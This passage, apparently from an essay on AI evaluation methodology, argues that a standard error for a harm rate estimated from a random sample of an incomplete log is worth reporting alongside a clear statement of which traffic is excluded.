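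A standard error is easier to justify for a random sample from an incomplete log than for an opt-in survey, because the developer drew the sample at random. The design-based standard error is correct for the sampled log. It shows whether labelling more responses would help, and it can help separate chance from other sources of error. For example, without the binomial error, nobody could tell that the miss on calculator hacking was too large to be bad luck. If the exclusions stay the same from week to week, the standard error also helps track changes in the covered traffic.

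The objection is that readers will apply the interval to all traffic. Dominitz and Manski describe this in polling, where pollsters quantify only the sampling error and journalists report it as the total error. A large log makes the mistake worse because the interval becomes narrow enough to look authoritative.

When a random sample comes from an incomplete log, reporting the standard error seems better than leaving it out, as long as the developer states beside it which traffic the log covers and what share is excluded. For example, a developer could write that the harm rate was 0.1% ± 0.014 percentage points in eligible consumer chats, which made up 90% of traffic, and that the overall rate would be 0.19% if the excluded chats were harmful ten times as often. User reports and hand-written prompts are not drawn at random from a log, so an interval for real traffic would depend entirely on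 a model of how they came about. Without a credible model, it is better to report only the counts.
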